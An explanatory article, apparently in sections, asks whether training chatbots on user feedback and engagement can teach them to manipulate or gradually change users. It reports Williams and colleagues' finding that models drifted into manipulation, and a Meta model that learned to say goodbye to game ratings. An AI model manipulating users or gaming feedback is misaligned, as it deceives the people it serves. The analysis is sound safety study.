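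When each turn received only its own immediate reward, training collapsed. Many useful moves, such as a question that narrows down the possibilities, earn nothing until later. So would a remark that prepares someone to change their mind. The most successful scoring method also gave later rewards less weight, which favours early progress and discourages slow influence.

Real users can be easier for a model to work with than simulated ones. In a guessing game, the trained models scored between 0.56 and 0.61 with a simulated player and 0.78 with real people, who offered more helpful clues. But those people wanted the model to succeed. Someone who notices a chatbot trying to change their mind may be less cooperative, and the researchers didn't test persuasion on real people.

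Companies can also train chatbots to keep people talking or coming back. Williams and colleagues give the example of Chai Research, which described in a 2023 paper training its chatbots for engagement. But higher engagement wouldn't show that a chatbot had changed its users, who may talk longer because they enjoy the conversation more.

The researchers also cite studies from 2022 and 2023 as empirical evidence that recommender systems can have incentives to influence people to get better feedback. To show that training on long-term outcomes taught a system to act on such an incentive, a study would have to distinguish users the system had changed from users who simply liked the recommendations.

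### What has changed in the skeptic's calculation?

Turn-level credit can undo some of the dilution that made influence hard to detect. In the earlier example, rating ten replies together instead of separately raised the number of conversations needed to detect a remark's effect from 2,500 to 250,000. Scoring the user's next message could bring that number back to about 2,500 if reactions reflected the remark's appeal as clearly as ratings of single replies would. Reactions are also far more plentiful than clicks, because anyone who continues the conversation has to write something.

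Slow influence can also become easier to learn if it visibly changes the conversation before the rating. Suppose the remark about tiredness raises the share of hikers who later mention wanting a rest by 20 percentage points, and those who mention it click thumbs up five percentage points more often. Together, these effects raise the share of thumbs up by one percentage point (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). Detecting that increase directly takes 90,000 rated conversations when half of them contain the remark. But detecting the first effect takes 225 conversations, and detecting the second takes about 3,600 if half the hikers mention wanting a rest. A critic that recognised the intermediate step could, in principle, learn the value of the remark from a small fraction of the data.

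This shortcut works only if the remark affects the rating through that step alone, and if wanting a rest causes the higher rating. Hikers who mention wanting a rest may just be more relaxed people who rate everything generously. If so, the model would learn to make people say they want a rest without earning more thumbs up, much as Meta's model learned to say goodbye.

The newer methods help less when a model rarely tries a manipulative strategy, because they can divide the credit for it across turns only after the model has tried it. In UserRL, models that first imitated examples kept improving, while those that started with reinforcement learning levelled off early. An ordinary developer wouldn't knowingly provide examples of manipulation, but a model could still arrive at it through small changes to harmless replies, as Williams and colleagues found in short conversations.

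The effect of gradual influence on real users' ratings is also unknown. If the benefit of influencing someone comes only after the conversation ends, dividing credit more accurately among its turns makes no difference.
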